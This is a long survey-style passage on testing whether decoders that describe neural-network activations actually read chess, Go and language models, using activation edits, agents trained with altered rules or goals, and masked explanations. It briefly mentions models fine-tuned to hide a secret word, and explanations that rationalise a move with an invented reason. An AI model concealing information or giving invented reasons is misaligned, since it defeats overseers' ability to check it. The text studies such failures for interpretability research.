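Karvonen also edited the model's representation of player skill, which isn't part of the board state. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak players, and added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activations. Against the lowest level of Stockfish, this raised the 16-layer model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%.

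This edit would be a good test for a decoder. A language model can judge the players' strength from the moves in the record, and the skill vector changes the network's estimate of that strength without changing the record. If asked how strong the players are, a decoder relying on the record should give the same answer before and after the edit.

#### Copying activations from an altered puzzle

Another way to edit activations is *activation patching*, which replaces some of them with activations from a slightly different board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with an Lc0 network of 109 million parameters, using about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

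For each puzzle, the researchers generated many small changes to the board, such as adding, removing or moving a piece. They selected changes that had a large effect on the strong network's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's output, so that the changes would mainly affect a network that could look further ahead. Then they ran the strong network on the original puzzle and replaced its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered puzzle.

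The square that mattered most depended on the layer. In early layers it was the square the researchers had altered, and in late layers it was the square where the winning move lands. In the middle layers, a third square became important, the one where the player's following move would land. Replacing the activations on that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50% to about 37%.

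The altered board affects different parts of the activations at different depths. Editing the activations at f6 in a late layer might not change the agent's choice, because the information about the knight has already reached other squares.

#### Editing single features of BT4

The edits in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* are the most useful for testing a decoder, because Lin, Jin and colleagues worked on BT4, the agent that LLAMIA reads. They trained additional networks to break BT4's computations down into thousands of *features*, most of them inactive in any given position. Some have clear meanings, such as "own pawn here". If a feature has strength $a$ and adds the direction $W$ to the activations $h$, they edit it with

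$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, W,$$

so that $\alpha = -1$ erases it.

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White can give checkmate with Qxh7. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives the pawn capture fxg7. A black rook on f7 would defend h7 if a knight on g7 weren't in the way. One BT4 feature marks squares that an opposing rook covers along a rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied it to h7, as if the rook's protection extended through the knight. The probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, and several later features connected with the queen's attack weakened or disappeared.

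The rook edit could distinguish a faithful answer from one based on recovering the board. It changes only which square the rook seems to protect, leaving the features for the rook, the knight and the pawn unchanged. A decoder that worked out the board from the activations and then applied the rules of chess should still say that the rook doesn't defend h7.

Lin and colleagues also checked an edit against a real change to the board. Taking White's own pawn off g2 makes BT4 choose the mate, even though the pawn seems to have nothing to do with it. They compared this with keeping the pawn on the board and erasing only the feature that detects it:

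| Move | Real board | Board without the pawn | Real board with the feature erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The edit had almost the same effect as removing the pawn. These numbers come from a single position, though, and other features may be harder to isolate.

#### The step nobody seems to have taken

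All of these researchers checked their edits against the network's play. No published study appears to have passed such an edit to a trained decoder for a chess or Go network. Harini and colleagues came closest. They swapped some of LLAMIA's 32 vectors for vectors from other examples, but they didn't target a chosen feature, and they retrained LLAMIA with the swaps in place.

The necessary parts already exist for BT4. A researcher could erase the g2 pawn feature, take the resulting activations from layer 14, and ask LLAMIA which move the engine prefers. The correct answer would change from fxg7 to Qxh7. A decoder that found the checkmate by itself would say Qxh7 both times, and its wrong answer before the edit would show that it wasn't reading BT4's choice. QUEEN uses BT5, so the researcher would first have to find the corresponding features in that network.

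### Edited activations and language decoders

Researchers have run similar tests on decoders that read language models, in particular *natural language autoencoders*. In these, a decoder describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The decoder doesn't answer questions, so researchers check whether its description mentions the edited feature.

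#### Adding a concept

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed nearly the whole procedure. They made vectors for 58 concepts by comparing pairs of passages, then added one vector at a time to layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while it processed ordinary documents. After Qwen had computed its later layers, the decoder described the result, and another language model judged whether the description mentioned the concept. They required evidence that an edit changed Qwen's own behaviour before using it to judge the decoder, so they excluded xylophones because that vector didn't make Qwen write about them.

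Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard decoder on activations from layer 24, but its output mentioned the added concept more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that received activations from all the layers from 8 to 35 did better than the standard one, which they note is unsurprising because those layers include the one they edited.

They also found that training for accuracy made the decoder less sensitive to the edits. In 50 further rounds of training, a language model rewarded true claims about the document and what might follow it, and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate but mentioned the added concepts less often. This is likely because the concepts weren't in the documents, and the decoder had learned to leave out claims that didn't fit the document. QUEEN's training could have a similar effect, since its answer key always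 described the real board.

#### Combining the activations of three words

In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a decoder can describe a vector that no text produced. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For each one, they took a language model's activations for the first three words and calculated

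$$h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{man}} + h_{\text{woman}}.$$

If the decoder follows the arithmetic, its description should mention "queen", although none of the three inputs contained that word.

They formed 30,176 combinations from 573 word pairs and sampled four descriptions of each, using four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When the activations came from the position of the word itself, the descriptions named the target in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word ("man" in the example), but they mentioned the first added word ("king") in 27% to 34% of cases and the second ("woman") in 45% to 78%.

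A decoder might write "queen" only because it had already written about a king or a woman and then moved to a related word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore looked separately at descriptions that mentioned neither added word, and the target appeared even more often in these, in 91% to 95% of cases. Some words also suggest the target without any arithmetic, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq". So the researchers had the decoder describe the second added word's activation alone, and kept only the analogies where it never mentioned the target. Given the combined vector, the decoder still named the target in 77% to 82% of cases.

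The controls make it unlikely that a single input word explains the answers. The decoder could still be doing something like board recovery, detecting royalty and a woman in the vector and using its own knowledge to get "queen" before it writes anything. The study also reports no test of how the original language model behaves when it processes the combined vector. The study is good evidence that the decoder responds to edits, but it doesn't establish that the decoder and the model interpret them the same way.

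### Objections to the test

#### The decoder may never have seen anything like the edited activations

A decoder trained only on real activations might respond unpredictably to edited ones. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suspect this of vectors made by subtracting one activation from another. All of a model's activations have a large component in common, and subtraction removes it. If $c$ is the common component and $s$ is what is specific to each word, then

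$$h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{man}} + h_{\text{woman}} = c + (s_{\text{king}} - s_{\text{man}} + s_{\text{woman}}),$$

so their three-word combinations keep one copy of $c$, as a real activation would. A plain difference between two activations keeps none.

Researchers can measure how unusual an edit is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the direction and length of edited activations with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. It also made the same edits at the next position in the text. These edits distorted the activations there by a similar amount but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so distortion alone couldn't explain the results. The equivalent in chess would be to erase a black pawn on a7 with an edit of the same size, which should leave the decoder's answer about d5 unchanged.

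If a decoder still answers that the knight defends d5 after the edit, the researcher needs to check whether it can give any other answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned decoders with blind spots for particular concepts. To check for this, the researcher can take the knight off the real board, run the agent, and give the decoder the resulting activations, unedited and without a text board. If the decoder answers that nothing defends d5, it can read the knight's absence, and the edit was either incomplete or too unusual. If it still names the knight, the problem is more basic than a flawed edit.

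Another option is to train the decoder on edited activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained decoders further on vectors that included differences between a language model and versions of it fine-tuned to hide a secret word. For versions left out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% with Gemma-3-12B. However, this training changes the decoder that the researcher set out to test. If the retrained decoder succeeds, that shows the information is readable, but not that the original decoder was reading it.

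#### The real board may survive in other layers

QUEEN's decoder reads every layer of BT5. If a researcher erases the knight at layer 10, layers 1 to 9 still represent it, and the decoder can use those layers to answer correctly about the real board. LLAMIA avoids this problem because it reads only layer 14, but a late edit can miss information that has already spread to other squares.

Lin and colleagues found such duplication in BT4. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the information that White's bishop on d3 controls h7. Blocking that information in all three lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's strength lowered the probability to 0.7%, but this more than cancels the features, which makes the activations less natural.

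The usual solution is to edit the activations in more places. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing Othello-GPT at one layer has some effect, but editing several layers works better. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports edits to even more places in GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. One edit makes "polite" describe the economists in a sentence instead of the tourists. For each edit, the researchers changed every representation, at any word or layer, that their analysis predicted would differ. Across 31 types of edit, the model behaved as expected 90.3% of the time. The researchers also found that the model stores a word's identity mostly at that word, but spreads information about sentence structure more widely. If chess networks are similar, it should be easier to erase a piece than a relationship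 such as "this knight defends that pawn".

Edits to pieces are safest at the start of the network, before information moves between squares. But an Lc0 network also receives the seven previous positions, so a knight that has stood on f6 for several moves appears more than once, and the researcher has to erase it from the history too. The researcher can then check whether anything remains by applying a probe for the knight to every layer that the decoder reads.

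#### The decoder may follow an edit that the agent ignores

Activations can contain information that has no effect on the agent's move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), researchers studied a language model that plays a board game. They made 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board of each pair to the other. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the edit and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. The same edit at layers 13, 17 and 21 didn't change its behaviour. A decoder that read one of those earlier layers might describe the other board accurately, even though that information didn't affect the model's choice.

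Confirming the agent's response before questioning the decoder guards against this. Confirming several consequences is more convincing, because many edits could raise the probability of one capture by accident. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies the same principle to a model that tracks a changing state. After editing the state, the researchers also changed the next move, and the model's new state changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited state and not just producing a fixed answer. In the knight example, the agent should start to value the capture on d5 and stop treating e4 and h7 as squares the knight guards.

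Edits that don't change the agent's move can still be informative if the question is precise. A decoder that reports such an edit may be right about what the activations represent but wrong about why the agent chose its move. A network's output can also override information that earlier layers use. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the look-ahead experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the final policy does not choose a solution found in earlier layers. It again found single connections with unusually large effects, including one in the same part of the network that Jenner and colleagues had identified.

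Varying the strength of the edit would help distinguish the two cases. The researcher could erase 10% of the knight's feature, then 20%, and so on, recording the probability of the capture on d5 and the decoder's answer at each step. Suppose the decoder stops mentioning the knight at 30%, but the agent doesn't start favouring the capture until 80%. Between those points, the decoder's explanation would no longer fit the agent's choice.

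## Agents trained to play in non-standard ways

Editing a normal agent's activations can make it disagree with standard chess knowledge, but the edited activations may be unlike any the agent would produce by itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a *non-standard agent* on different rules, goals or data. Its activations are unedited, and textbook answers about it are wrong in a whole class of positions, rather than only in the occasional position where a normal agent prefers an unusual move.

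Nobody appears to have published a test of a game decoder on an agent trained to play in non-standard ways. Bhaskar and colleagues report results for QUEEN only with BT5, and Harini and colleagues used LLAMIA only with standard Lc0 networks and KataGo. LLAMIA's models were not public in October 2026, so outside researchers couldn't test them this way. The closest experiment used language models.

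### Scrambled facts about invented people

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a decoder's answers come from what the target model has learned or from the decoder's own prior knowledge. They invented 72 people with common names and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The attributes first suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked biryani and cricket. They then made a second version, PersonaQA-Shuffled, by shuffling the attributes among the people, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France and liked skiing.

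Two language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the texts for each version. Their decoder had learned to read activations by training on the *LatentQA* data, which did not include these people. They gave the target a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", passed the target's activations to the decoder, and asked the decoder for the person's country or other attributes.

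The decoder rarely gave the shuffled facts that the target had been taught. Every person also has an original set of attributes, so Li and colleagues could score the decoder against those too. The last column is calculated from the other two, and its values are minimums because an answer can occasionally match both sets.

| Attribute | Matches the shuffled fact | Matches the original fact | Matches neither (at least) |
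|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Food | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Music genre | 6% | 49% | 45% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% | 57% |

The decoder gave the original country 94% of the time, although the target was trained on texts that gave a different one. It probably recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name, the equivalent of board recovery. Someone's favourite drink is much harder to guess from their name, and the decoder's answers about drinks matched almost nothing.

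When the target had learned the original facts, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. But it named those same countries even more often when the target had learned a shuffled version with different countries. The 72% is therefore not good evidence that the decoder was reading the target's knowledge, though it would have looked that way without the shuffled version.

The 94% could still partly reflect what the target represents. Llama's earlier training included a lot of text about names and countries, so its activations may still link Mohammad Aziz to Pakistan. It may also retrieve the taught country only when asked about it, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" contains no such question. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned its facts in a third version, which used invented names, countries and foods. The target could complete 50% to 92% of those facts, depending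 on the attribute, while the decoder got none right.

Karvonen and colleagues later rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and tested decoders with more varied training. With open-weight models, an untrained decoder got about 5% of the shuffled facts right and the trained ones got about 14%. Accuracy reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, so decoders can recover some facts of this kind. The open-weight targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have firmly represented the facts.

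Some of this uncertainty doesn't arise in games. A chess network computes a policy for every position it receives, so no one has to find the right question to elicit its preference.

### Choosing a non-standard agent

#### Altered rules

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explores alternative rules for chess, including a version without castling. An agent trained on that version can't follow the standard advice to castle early, but it may be a poor test because an Lc0 network's input records who may still castle. If the no-castling agent receives the same kind of input with all castling rights removed, a decoder could recover that information and work out from ordinary chess knowledge that castling is impossible.

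A rule change that the input doesn't reveal would be better. Suppose an agent learns a version of chess in which stalemating the opponent wins the game. White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d7, Black has only a king on d8, and it is White's turn. In standard chess this is a draw, because White must either give up the pawn or play the king to d6, which is stalemate. Under the new rule, the king move wins. Asked which side is winning according to the network, a decoder that recovers the board should answer that the game is drawn, while one that reads the agent should answer White.

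#### Altered goals

An agent trained to lose would go against standard advice in most positions. But a decoder could correctly answer many questions about who is winning by reversing its own judgement. Naming the agent's exact move would be harder, because most positions offer many bad moves.

The altered goal also has to affect the layers that the decoder reads. A researcher could make a normal agent play terribly by reversing its policy scores at the end, but this would leave the earlier activations unchanged. A decoder that read layer 14 could then describe the agent's original preference accurately and still get the final move wrong. Training the whole network to lose makes this mismatch less likely, but the researcher would still need to check for it.

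#### Altered piece values

A researcher could reward an agent for keeping its bishops as well as for winning, so that it learns to refuse trades that a good player would accept. The agent would depart from standard play mainly when it could exchange a bishop for something more valuable. Positions without such an exchange would serve as a control, since the decoder should still give normal answers there.

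Altered piece values could also help researchers check a decoder's explanations of why an agent chose a move, which they can't check from an ordinary agent's outputs. If the agent declines to give up a bishop for a rook, the reward for bishops is probably the cause. A decoder that explains the refusal by inventing a tactical problem with taking the rook is probably rationalising the move.

#### Shuffled starting positions

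Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to study a 270-million-parameter network that Google DeepMind had trained on standard chess. They collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as control of the centre and strong knight outposts. They then trained three kinds of probe on the network's activations for standard positions to detect these concepts, and tested the probes on the Chess960 positions.

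Accuracy fell for every concept and every kind of probe. The smallest drop was from 70.6% to 69.2%, for control of the centre, and the largest was from 79.6% to 67.9%, for knight outposts. In percentage points, most of the drops were smaller than the "10–20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes may also have learned patterns specific to standard positions. Training the probes on Chess960 instead improved half of the 18 results and worsened the other half, though there were only 240 training positions.

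The network in this study is a normally trained agent examined in unfamiliar positions. Even an agent trained on Chess960 would be a weak test, because good play there mostly follows the same principles as standard chess, which a decoder could apply once it had recovered the board. The study is more useful as a warning that unfamiliar positions can make activations harder to read, even for a simple probe.

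### Go networks and encircling groups

Even standard Go agents misjudge one kind of position that people find easy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, with KataGo searching deeply enough to play far above human level.

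The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring around a smaller group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

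A decoder that answers from good knowledge of Go should say that the ring is in danger, while one that reads KataGo should report that the network evaluates it as safe. KataGo's value output gives the correct answer to "Who does this network think is winning?", and its prediction of who will own each intersection gives the correct answers to questions about particular groups. The decoder could have been trained on this same network, so the researcher wouldn't need a new agent or bridge.

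Wang and colleagues compared boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations in layer 25 were fairly similar, but a few sets of numbers in layer 26 differed sharply. Giving a decoder the activations for both boards could make the test more precise, because a faithful decoder should change its answer only as much as KataGo's assessment changes.

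In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning also swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272. A researcher could ask the decoder who is ahead after every move and check whether its answers change when KataGo's estimate does. The comparison should use KataGo's estimate from a single pass, because search improves its judgement of these positions and the decoder doesn't receive the search results.

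#### Whether the weakness still exists

KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, so any test has to begin by checking the particular network. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

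- **Training on ring positions.** A new opponent won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat the opponents it had trained against. A fresh one still won 81% of games at 512 search steps per move, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defence.
- **A different architecture.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and it also lost to ring attacks.

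The successful attacks used rings of different shapes, though the differences hardly matter to a human player. A position that fooled one version of KataGo may therefore not fool another. The network that Harini and colleagues used for their Go decoder would need its own set of positions, chosen because it evaluates them incorrectly.

The decoder also has to be good enough at Go to get these positions right by itself. Qwen3 predicted human Go moves poorly from text alone, so it might answer that the ring is safe because large groups usually survive. It would then give the same answer as KataGo without reading KataGo. As with ordinary disagreement positions, the researcher should keep only the boards where a text-only version of the decoder answers that the ring is in danger.

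### Scoring each answer against two labels

Suppose a researcher trains an agent to keep its bishops and finds 300 positions where it declines to trade a bishop for a rook. Each position has two labels: the agent's actual move and the standard move, which makes the trade. The researcher asks four decoders which move the network prefers, then repeats the questions with activations from a normal agent that makes the trade every time. These are invented results:

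| Decoder | Source of activations | Keeps the bishop | Makes the trade | Another move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent | Non-standard agent | 240 | 30 | 30 |
| | Normal agent | 10 | 265 | 25 |
| Uses its own chess knowledge | Non-standard agent | 10 | 260 | 30 |
| | Normal agent | 10 | 260 | 30 |
| Has memorised the odd habit | Non-standard agent | 250 | 20 | 30 |
| | Normal agent | 250 | 20 | 30 |
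| Can't interpret the non-standard agent | Non-standard agent | 15 | 45 | 240 |
| | Normal agent | 10 | 265 | 25 |

If decoders were scored only on accuracy for the non-standard agent, the one that has memorised the agent's habit would rank first, with 250 correct answers. Testing it on the normal agent reveals the memorisation, because it gives the same answers even when they are wrong. Accuracy alone would also give low scores to both the decoder that uses its own knowledge and the one that can't interpret the new agent. Comparing their answers with the standard label distinguishes the two, since only the decoder that uses its own knowledge reliably names the textbook move.

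A simple model shows what the two labels make it possible to estimate. Let $r$ be the share of positions where the decoder reads the agent's move and $k$ the share where it falls back on the standard one. In the remaining share, $f = 1 - r - k$, it names an arbitrary move, which has probability $c$ of matching any particular label. The expected shares of answers that match the agent, standard play and neither are

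$$A = r + cf, \qquad S = k + cf, \qquad N = (1 - 2c)f.$$

For a position with 30 legal moves, $c$ is about 1/30, so lucky matches hardly matter. The decoder in the top row of the table has $A = 0.8$, $S = 0.1$ and $N = 0.1$, which gives $r \approx 0.80$ and $k \approx 0.10$.

Yes-or-no questions don't allow separate estimates of $r$ and $k$. An arbitrary answer has a one-in-two chance of matching either label, so $c = 1/2$, no answer can match neither, and

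$$A = \frac{1 + r - k}{2}.$$

On yes-or-no questions where the agent and the textbook disagree, a decoder that guesses at random scores 50%, and so does one that reads the agent half the time and uses textbook knowledge the other half. It is better to ask for a move, a square or a group of stones. In the Go test, "Which group does this network expect to lose?" would be more informative than "Is this group safe?"

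### Keeping the test agent out of training

Training a decoder on the bishop-keeping agent would add the agent's habit to the decoder's own knowledge. Li and colleagues demonstrated this risk by teaching a decoder invented facts about a set of people, then training it to read activations. When the target had also learned invented facts of this kind, the decoder correctly answered between 15% and 33% of questions about people it had not seen in training, depending on the attribute.

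They then gave the decoder activations from an ordinary Llama that had never encountered any of these people. The decoder still gave the invented facts between 12% and 45% of the time, whereas one that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches were probably luck, but the higher scores suggest that the decoder was repeating what it had learned itself.

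The best test agent is therefore one the decoder was not trained on. A researcher could train the decoder on normal agents and on agents that overvalue knights, rooks or pawns, then test it on one that overvalues bishops. The training set needs normal agents because a decoder trained only on odd ones might learn to always predict strange moves. The test would be harder if the new agent's oddity did not involve piece values, for example if it played under a different stalemate rule.

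### When the decoder fails on an unfamiliar agent

A decoder trained only on normal agents might read them well but fail on a non-standard agent that stores information in a different format. Its answers might match neither label, or it might give textbook answers because it can't interpret the activations. Textbook answers about a non-standard agent therefore don't prove that the decoder ignored the activations of the agents it was trained on. Success on a non-standard agent is much stronger evidence that a decoder reads activations than failure is that it doesn't.

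Making every agent a fine-tuned copy of the same network would reduce the difference in format. Karvonen and colleagues relied on this when they trained decoders on original language models and applied them to fine-tuned copies. But light fine-tuning might change a chess network's choices only in its last layers, and a decoder that reads earlier layers would miss the change. Training the agent from scratch would probably change its evaluation more thoroughly but make its activations harder to read.

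Simple questions can help explain a failure. If the decoder can't identify the piece on e5 from the new agent's activations, the bridge isn't working for this agent. If it can, the researcher can train a small probe to predict the agent's move from the same activations and test it on new positions. If the probe recovers the bishop-keeping move 90% of the time, for example, while the decoder keeps recommending the trade, then the agent's choice is available in the activations and the decoder is failing to use it.

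### Checking that the agent is really different

The correct label has to come from the agent's actual play, because training may not produce the intended behavior in every position. An agent rewarded for keeping its bishops may still trade one for a rook when the rook is valuable enough. If it does so in 60 of 360 candidate positions, those 60 belong with the controls, because the textbook answer is correct for them.

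Questions about the agent's reasons need a further check, because the agent may have learned to avoid all exchanges. The explanation "it values its bishops highly" would then be wrong, even though it fits the reward. The researcher could test this by offering the agent a rook for a knight. If the agent makes that trade but refuses to give up a bishop for a rook in otherwise similar positions, the intended explanation becomes much more plausible, and the researcher can fairly expect the decoder to give it.

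## Whether an answer helps predict what the network will do

Suppose a decoder explains a move by writing that the network values its bishops highly. The network's policy and value outputs don't include reasons, so they can't confirm this. But if the explanation is true, reading it should help someone predict the network's moves. A researcher can therefore test explanations, as well as short answers, by giving them to a person or another language model and measuring how much they improve that reader's predictions.

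### Measuring the gain

The reader first predicts the agent's move from the board alone, then again from the board and the decoder's answer. Let $x$ be the board, $d$ the answer, $m$ the move the agent prefers, and $q$ the probability the reader gives that move. The gain from the answer, in bits, is

$$G = \log_2 q(m \mid x, d) - \log_2 q(m \mid x).$$

An answer that raises the probability from 25% to 50% gains 1 bit, and one that lowers it from 50% to 25% loses 1 bit. The researcher averages these gains and losses over many positions.

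The board-alone score has to be subtracted because a reader who knows the standard moves can read any answer, even an empty one, and still often predict correctly what the network will do.

Subtracting the reader's score without the answers from its score with them removes the effect of the reader's chess knowledge, but not the decoder's. Suppose a weak reader predicts the agent's move in 40 of 100 positions from the board alone. With advice from a strong language model that never received the activations, the reader gets 65 right, because good chess advice helps predict an agent that plays well. With the decoder's answers, the reader gets 70 right. That is 30 points more than with the board alone, but only five of those points are evidence that the decoder read the agent. The test therefore needs a third condition, in which the answers come from a decoder that has the board as text and no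 activations. Disagreement positions and non-standard agents would make the contrast sharper, because ordinary good advice then points to a move the agent doesn't play.

The researcher also has to mask the move named in the answer. Otherwise, if the answer is "the network prefers the knight move to f5 because it attacks g7", the reader can copy the move and ignore the reason. A true reason and an invented one would then get the same score.

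### Masked explanations of chess moves

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) ran a test of this kind on a language model's explanations of its own moves. GPT-4.1-mini chose moves in endgame puzzles from Lichess and explained each move in three styles: briefly, with calculations, and as a teacher would. For 50 of the puzzles, two other language models then tried to name the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

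There were six conditions. Strict masking removed written moves and other direct mentions of them. Maximal masking also removed the names of squares and words about promoting a pawn. "Readable" is the share of cases in which the reader named at least one move that the software could extract, and "match" is the share in which its first guess was GPT-4.1-mini's move. Each row combines the three styles, so it covers about 150 cases.

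| What the reader received | Llama-3.3-70B, readable | Llama-3.3-70B, match | Qwen3-32B, readable | Qwen3-32B, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board only | 51.0% | 4.7% | 37.6% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 20.1% | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 43.6% | 7.3% | 36.9% | 2.0% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 42.3% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 2.7% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 37.6% | 0.7% | 38.9% | 1.3% |
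| Board and full explanation | 87.9% | 68.0% | 82.6% | 73.7% |

Both readers usually found the move when it was left in. When it was masked, Llama made only about four more correct guesses than it did from the board alone, and both readers' margins of error include zero gain.

Parfenova counted unreadable answers as wrong, and there were so many that the small differences are hard to interpret. Among readable answers only, Llama matched about 9% of the moves from the board and 17% with a masked explanation, while Qwen matched about 2% and 5 to 6%. The explanations may help, but these percentages are based on very few correct guesses.

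A second experiment had Qwen2.5-32B assign a probability to every legal move, which avoided unreadable answers. With maximally masked explanations, GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked among the top three 4 to 12 percentage points more often, depending on the style. With full explanations, it ranked first 30 to 50 points more often.

In this experiment, explanations from other puzzles made the correct solution 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to appear in the top three for two of the three styles. The board alone is therefore a fairer baseline than an irrelevant explanation. Llama scored 7.3% with a masked explanation and 0.7% with an irrelevant one, but most of that difference comes from the irrelevant text misleading the reader.

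Parfenova also used GPT-4.1-mini as a reader, on the full set of 200 puzzles. It recovered 38% to 40% of its own moves from strictly masked explanations, whereas Llama and Qwen recovered 6% to 10%. It may have looked at the board and chosen the same move again. The board-alone control covers only Llama and Qwen, so that effect can't be subtracted from GPT-4.1-mini's score.

The small gains are weak evidence about LLAMIA or QUEEN, because this study had no separate agent and no activations. GPT-4.1-mini also played poorly, finding the puzzle's solution only about 8% of the time, and the readers may have been too weak to work out which move a good reason supported. The study's design still applies to decoders, as does its evidence that an unmasked move can account for nearly all of a reader's success.

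After strict masking, 57% of the explanations that Parfenova sampled still contained words about promotion, which can reveal the move. Maximal masking removes those words, but it would also remove both squares from "the knight on f5 attacks g7", leaving little of the reason.

### Predicting what happens on another board

A researcher can avoid masking by asking the reader about a position that the decoder's answer doesn't mention. Suppose the decoder writes that the network prefers a knight move because g7 is weak. The researcher adds a defender to g7, runs the agent on the new board, and asks the reader whether the agent will still choose the knight move. The agent's move shows whether the reader predicted correctly, and the reader can't copy the prediction from the decoder's answer.

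If the reader is asked to predict whether altering a position will change the agent's move, its accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. When Parfenova moved a king or pawn in 25 puzzles, the language model's move changed in 96% of the altered positions, so a reader that always predicted a change would have been right almost every time. A better test would use alterations that change the agent's move about half the time.

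Similar tests on language models have had discouraging results. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and other researchers tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than predicting from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If the same is true of chess networks, even a perfectly faithful decoder would be of little use on this test.

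Descriptions of activations can still help a reader with other questions. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts about documents, such as the period a book came from or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the document itself, with almost every wording of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone, which left less room for the descriptions to help. Similarly, if a chess reader can already predict the agent well from the board, a faithful answer will barely improve its score.

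### Help with playing well

A related test of a description is whether it helps someone play. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had language models describe Stockfish's strategy for a puzzle, then gave the description to a player. The strategy was a small tree with Stockfish's best move at each turn and up to three replies by the opponent.

While the player solved the puzzle, the researchers tried up to three opposing moves at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst. A description that covered only the expected line would therefore do badly. The score is the player's estimated chance of winning from the final position, according to Stockfish. These are the averages for 100 puzzles:

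| What the player received besides the board | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Keywords for the puzzle's themes | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| o3's description, written from the keywords | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| o3's description, written from Stockfish's strategy | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Stockfish's strategy as raw data | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Stockfish itself scored 0.88. People also did better with help. On a separate set of 30 puzzles, 30 students averaged 0.44 without help, 0.51 with o3's descriptions and 0.53 with explanations from a chess manual.

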